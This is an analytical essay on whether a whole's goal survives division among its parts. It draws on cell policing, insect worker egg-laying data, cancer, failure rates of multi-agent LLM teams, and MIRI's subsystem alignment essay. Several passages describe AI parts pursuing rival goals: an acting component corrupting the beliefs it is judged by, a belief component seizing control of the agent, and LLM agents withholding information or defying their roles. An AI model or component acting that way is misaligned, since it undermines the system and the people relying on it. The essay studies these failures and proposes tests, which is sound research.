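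Shen and colleagues then sampled 90 organisations that differed in structure, size, roles and how many members were told to ignore ethics. A smaller share of such members made the proposals more ethical, while the choice of structure had only a slight effect. Within this range, the members' goals predicted the result better than the way they were organised, although organising copies of the same model had already made a large difference.

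That difference does not by itself show that the whole acted against a goal that all its parts shared. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A copy that behaves well when it handles the whole task may behave differently as a cost analyst. A decisive test would first check that every member, in its own role and with its own information, prefers the same outcome, and only then rearrange the members.

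## Whether a whole's goal survives being handed to its parts

A part can serve a whole because it holds the whole's goal, because it holds a different goal that happens to serve the whole, or because something polices it by making selfish behaviour unprofitable. In the two-cell organism, a cell that cares only about the organism's health, V, holds the whole's goal. A cell that would gain only 2 from dividing, rather than 3, has a different goal but still serves the organism, because it would also lose 2.5 by dividing.

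Policing can restrain a cell that would gain the full 3 by dividing. Suppose the body destroys the extra cells with probability *p*. The cell then gains 3(1 − *p*) on average by dividing and still loses 2.5, so it does better not to divide if *p* is more than 1/6. This works only because a cell that the body catches has already damaged the organism and bears half the loss. If destroying the extra cells also restored V, the cell would lose nothing from a failed attempt, and it would divide whenever it had any chance of escaping.

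An observer who sees that a cell doesn't divide can't tell which of the three explanations is right, but changing the circumstances can distinguish them. If the gain from dividing rises to 6, a cell whose only goal is V still doesn't divide, a cell with its own goal does, and a policed cell does unless the body destroys the extra cells more than 58% of the time. If policing stops, only the policed cell changes its behaviour.

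### A plan that turns on the radio

A part can also fail the whole while doing exactly what it was asked. Suppose a robot has to put a box into storage, and must grip a second object on the way. A planner in its program is given the current situation and the goal of gripping that object. It returns a plan to turn on the radio and then grip the object. The plan works, but turning on the radio looks useless.

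Whether the planner performs badly depends on the rest of the program. If a higher-level component penalizes every step, the planner is wasteful, but only because the program didn't pass that penalty down to it. If a higher-level component's goal is to have the radio on, the planner is performing well, although its instructions don't mention the radio. Another component may also have already detected the extra step and classified it as too minor to fix.

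A component's job is therefore to do whatever the component calling it needs. If the program keeps running the planner's suggestions until the robot has gripped the object, the planner's job is probably gripping, even if the labels in the code are meaningless. An observer can work out the other components' jobs in the same way and combine them to estimate the whole program's goal, though several goals may fit.

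Minsky's salesman Charles, who sold radios that his firm couldn't deliver, was in the same position as the planner. The copies of Claude in Shen and colleagues' organisations were too. Their managers gave them narrow tasks and left out ethics. A part that seems to have a rival goal may just be following an incomplete order.

### Stairs without a house

Passing down the complete goal would avoid this problem but remove most of the benefit of dividing the work. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives the example of an agent that builds houses and creates a part to build the stairs. If the part cares only about stairs, it may build them at the expense of the house. If it cares about everything that makes a good house, the agent has created a second house-builder and has not simplified its task. The part needs a smaller goal that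 still depends on the larger one.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge its success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, it may find it easier to corrupt the beliefs than to succeed. In a comment, Garrabrant describes the opposite danger, in which a powerful belief-forming part gains control of the agent and makes the world simpler so that it is easier to predict. He considers both stories unrealistic and expects real failures to be less orderly.

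A designer who doesn't know how to build a part may search through many candidates and keep one that performs well. The search selects for behaviour, so the chosen part may have a different goal that led to the right behaviour during the search. Such a part serves the whole only while conditions resemble those of the search. For example, an agent that wants pizza might end up with a part that likes kneading dough. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced animals that want many other things.

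Two commenters on the essay doubt that ordinary parts are so dangerous. Rohin Shah points out that he can write a blog post without thinking about his wider aims, and he still doesn't spend unlimited time perfecting each sentence. His subgoal seems to come with limits on time and methods. Another commenter, who builds machine-learning models, notes that engineers can restrict what a component's output affects, so a component that only chooses which items to show a user can do little harm, however clever it is.

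Both replies work well for parts with small, familiar tasks. They are less helpful for a cell or a company department, which has to deal with situations nobody foresaw and so needs more room to act.

### Why worker bees rarely lay eggs

Social insects provide the best measurements of policing. In many species of bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so natural selection favours laying. But workers that lay do less work, and a colony in which every worker laid would die.

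Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate what share of workers would lay eggs if nothing stopped them. For a large colony, the share is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness among workers. If the queen mates once, *r* is 0.75 and the share is 14%. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so *r* is 0.3 and the share is 54%. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs, and other workers eat most of those workers' eggs.

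Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They defined the effectiveness of policing as how much less likely a worker's egg is to survive than a queen's, and counted a worker as laying if dissection showed active ovaries. The table shows six of the ten species.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with a queen | Workers laying, without a queen |
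|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Honeybee (*Apis mellifera*) | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |

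In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94 across all ten species. Workers also laid more where they were more closely related (correlation 0.82), although they should have laid less if kinship were the main restraint. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers did lay less (correlation −0.79). Both results for colonies with a queen held when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry among the species.

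Ten species are a small sample, and not all of them fit. Saxon wasp workers are as likely to lay eggs with a queen as without one, although policing destroys most of them when a queen is present. Losing the queen also affects more than the level of policing. A colony without a queen will soon die out and can reproduce only through a last batch of workers' sons. Egg-laying then serves the colony too, so the honeybee's rise from 0.07% to 36.4% may overstate the effect of policing.

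A female bee larva usually passes on more of her genes by becoming a queen than by becoming a worker. Honeybee workers prevent this by underfeeding most larvae, and only about 0.01% become queens. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't use food to control what a larva becomes. Up to 20% become queens, the share Ratnieks and Wenseleers predict for larvae free to choose. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

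Policing requires workers with a motive to police, and in honeybees relatedness provides one. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is half of *r*, which is 0.375 if the queen mated once but 0.15 in honeybees. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg therefore favours closer relatives. In the terms used above, the police have a different goal that happens to serve the colony, and they hold the other workers to it.

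Hornets police too, even though their queens usually mate once, so relatedness doesn't explain all policing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* points to another reason, the harm to the colony when workers reproduce. Kinship still matters, however. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* cites a strong association between monogamy, which raises relatedness, and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals. Wenseleers and Ratnieks agree that high relatedness was probably necessary for insect workers to evolve.

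Policing also gives parts a reason to evade it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells become dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies.

### Cancer and the single-cell bottleneck

Animal bodies have far less internal conflict than insect colonies, largely because each body grows from one cell. Biologists call this the single-cell bottleneck. It makes the cells of a body genetically identical except for new mutations, so a liver cell that never reproduces outside the body still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation.

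The bottleneck also limits how far a mutation can spread if it makes cells multiply but harms the body. If the mutation arises in a liver cell, that cell's descendants die with the body. If it arises in an egg or sperm, every cell of the offspring inherits it, so the mutant cells have no normal neighbours to exploit, and natural selection acts on the body as a whole.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* shows what can happen without a bottleneck. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into one body. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk, which lifts the others as spores. If several strains gather, one can cheat by contributing fewer cells to the stalk.

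A bottleneck can't stop mutations that arise as the body grows. A cell that divides faster than its neighbours, or ignores signals to stop, leaves more descendants, and some of these acquire further mutations that help them multiply. Selection among cells has then returned, and the result can be cancer. Animals have several defences against it:

- Damaged cells can destroy themselves.
- The protective ends of chromosomes shorten in most dividing cells, which limits how often a cell lineage can divide.
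- Immune cells kill some abnormal cells.
- In many animals, the cells that will make eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in life, so a mutation elsewhere in the body can't enter the next generation.

Researchers disagree about whether these cells, or the tumour they form, have a goal. Levin thinks a cancer cell pursues small goals of its own. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly treats cancer as a loss of collective identity. But selection among cells would produce the same growth even if no cell had a goal, just as it makes bacteria resistant to a drug.

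The tumour as a whole has Nagel's marks of a goal, since it can draw in new blood vessels, grow back after surgery and recover from a drug that at first shrank it. But the recovery often happens because the drug kills the sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones to multiply, which doesn't require the tumour to have a goal. A tumour also tends to lack what Okasha calls unity of purpose, because its cell lineages compete with one another.

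A few tumours can more plausibly be said to have a goal. One that affects dogs spreads by mating and descends from the cells of a single animal that lived thousands of years ago. Because such a tumour reproduces from host to host, selection can favour traits that help the whole lineage to spread. In an ordinary tumour, cells that regularly stopped dividing in ways that helped the rest of the tumour to grow would be good evidence of a shared goal.

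### How teams of language models fail

Unlike cells, language models in a team don't compete to reproduce, so their failures show what can go wrong without that source of conflict. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of such teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The seven systems, which did different tasks, failed between 41% and 87% of the time. Experts identified 14 kinds of failure by reading about 150 records closely, and a language model then labelled the full set.

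Cemri and colleagues sort the failures by whether they come from the system's design, poor coordination or poor checking. The table below regroups them by what happened to the goal.

| What happened | Kinds of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| An agent lacked or missed information | Not knowing when to stop, not asking for clarification, losing or restarting the conversation, withholding information, ignoring another agent | 27.0% |
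| An agent departed from its task, role or reasoning | Disobeying the task or role, drifting off the task, acting against its own reasoning | 33.9% |
| An agent repeated finished work | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| The team stopped too early or checked badly | Ending early, checking too little, checking wrongly | 23.5% |

Parts pursuing a different goal from the whole's could explain at most the second row, and probably little of it. A user asked ChatDev, a system that simulates a software company, for a word game that picks a new random word each day without a fixed word list, but it produced a program with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues attribute such cases to badly designed roles, vague instructions or the limits of the model. An agent with a rival goal should stray in a consistent direction, but the 14 categories don't record direction.

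The first row contains clearer cases of a goal that never arrived. In one record, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the team repeatedly failed to log in. *MASLab* (2025) describes a cruder version of this problem in a system running on a small model. On two of three tests, more than half of the system's wrong results came from answers in the wrong format, which the rest of the system couldn't use.

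Changing how the agents were organised helped even when the model stayed the same. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original task raised it by 15.6%. Earlier checks had been superficial, and one chess program passed because it compiled, although it broke the rules of chess. Many failures remained after both changes.

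Most of these teams used GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may make fewer simple mistakes, such as repeating steps. But agents still had trouble passing on and checking information in research from 2026. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of forecasters in which other agents' criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, where agents worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

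*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes can interact. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses do no harm. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole.

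So these teams mostly fail because the parts receive only some of the goal or because nobody checks the result against it. They provide little evidence about what happens when a capable part has a goal of its own.

### Bennett's case for delegation

Bennett argues that more checks and tighter instructions, the apparent remedy, have a drawback. He models a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and organism. Each layer has a policy, meaning a constraint on behaviour, and he measures how much freedom that policy leaves. A "weak" policy leaves many behaviours open.

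His theorem, the Law of the Stack, limits how adaptable one layer can be by how weak the policy below it is. If the lower policy can be completed in *n* ways, then

*u* + *c* ≤ 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *c* is the number of correct outputs at the higher layer and *u* is its adaptability, meaning how many options its weakest correct policy leaves open beyond those outputs.

The proof is by counting. Each way of completing the cells' policy gives the organ at most one basic condition that it can distinguish. With three completions, the organ has at most three basic conditions and can combine them in at most 2³ = 8 ways, so no policy of the organ can leave more than eight options open. If tighter control of the cells reduces the completions to two, the limit falls to four.

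This is an upper limit, so loosening control of the cells doesn't guarantee a more adaptable organ. The limit is also often too high to matter. With 20 completions it is over a million, and halving it makes no difference to an organ that uses a few hundred options. Most importantly for nested systems, the theorem counts options regardless of whose goal they serve, so a cell that can divide without limit counts as having more options than one that can't.

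Bennett also argues that too much control can cause something like cancer. He represents each part by the set of policies it can live with, and the whole can act as one only if these sets overlap. Suppose cell A can live with policies 1, 2 and 3, and cell B with 3 and 4, so they can cooperate on policy 3. If a rule from above forbids policy 3, both cells can still act, but no longer together. He calls this splintering and stresses that the comparison to cancer is only an analogy.

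Insect workers pursued their own reproduction less where policing was more effective. This seems to conflict with Bennett's result, but the two concern different kinds of control. A worker whose eggs are eaten can still choose where to forage and when to repair the nest, whereas a rule that forbids the only policy on which the parts can cooperate prevents them from serving the whole. Bennett advises using the weakest constraints that still achieve the whole's purpose, which is compatible with strictly policing a few harmful actions.

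### Free to adapt, but not to defect

The immune system shows that a body can give its cells a lot of freedom and still use the results. During an infection, B cells, which make antibodies, rapidly mutate their antibody genes and compete for signals they need to survive. The cells whose antibodies bind well to the invader multiply, and most of the others die. The body can therefore produce effective antibodies without a design set in advance. This freedom is risky because many lymphomas arise from B cells at this stage, and some antibodies attack the body itself.

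B cells can adapt in this way because the body controls something every B cell needs and supplies it according to results. This resembles difference rewards, which reward each part for its own contribution. It requires a result the body can test, such as how well an antibody binds. Where the whole can't observe a part's contribution, Holmstrom's theorem about teams applies again, and giving the parts more freedom is more likely to harm the whole. Success at one level also doesn't guarantee success at the next, since a coalition can benefit a member while harming that member's own subagents.

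To find out whether freedom to adapt generally conflicts with loyalty to the whole, researchers would have to vary freedom and monitoring separately. For example, they could build teams of learning programs that either can or can't change their methods, with or without a monitor checking their work. They would then change the task so that the old methods fail and each program has a new way to benefit itself by harming the team. If, under the same monitoring, freer programs improved the team's results without diverting more effort to themselves, freedom and loyalty would be compatible. If every improvement came with more diverted effort, there would be a trade-off.

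A similar change of task can show whether a part has taken on the whole's goal. An agent that builds houses could ask its stair-building part to work on a bungalow, which needs no stairs. A part that builds stairs only for the sake of the house would build none there.

Tests like these can reveal that a part has a different goal, but passing them doesn't prove that the part shares the whole's goal. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should only ever print 1, when nobody can read its code. It might print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that it never will, an observer would have to watch for a time that grows faster with the program's length than any computable function. For complicated parts, the observer would also have to examine how they work internally.
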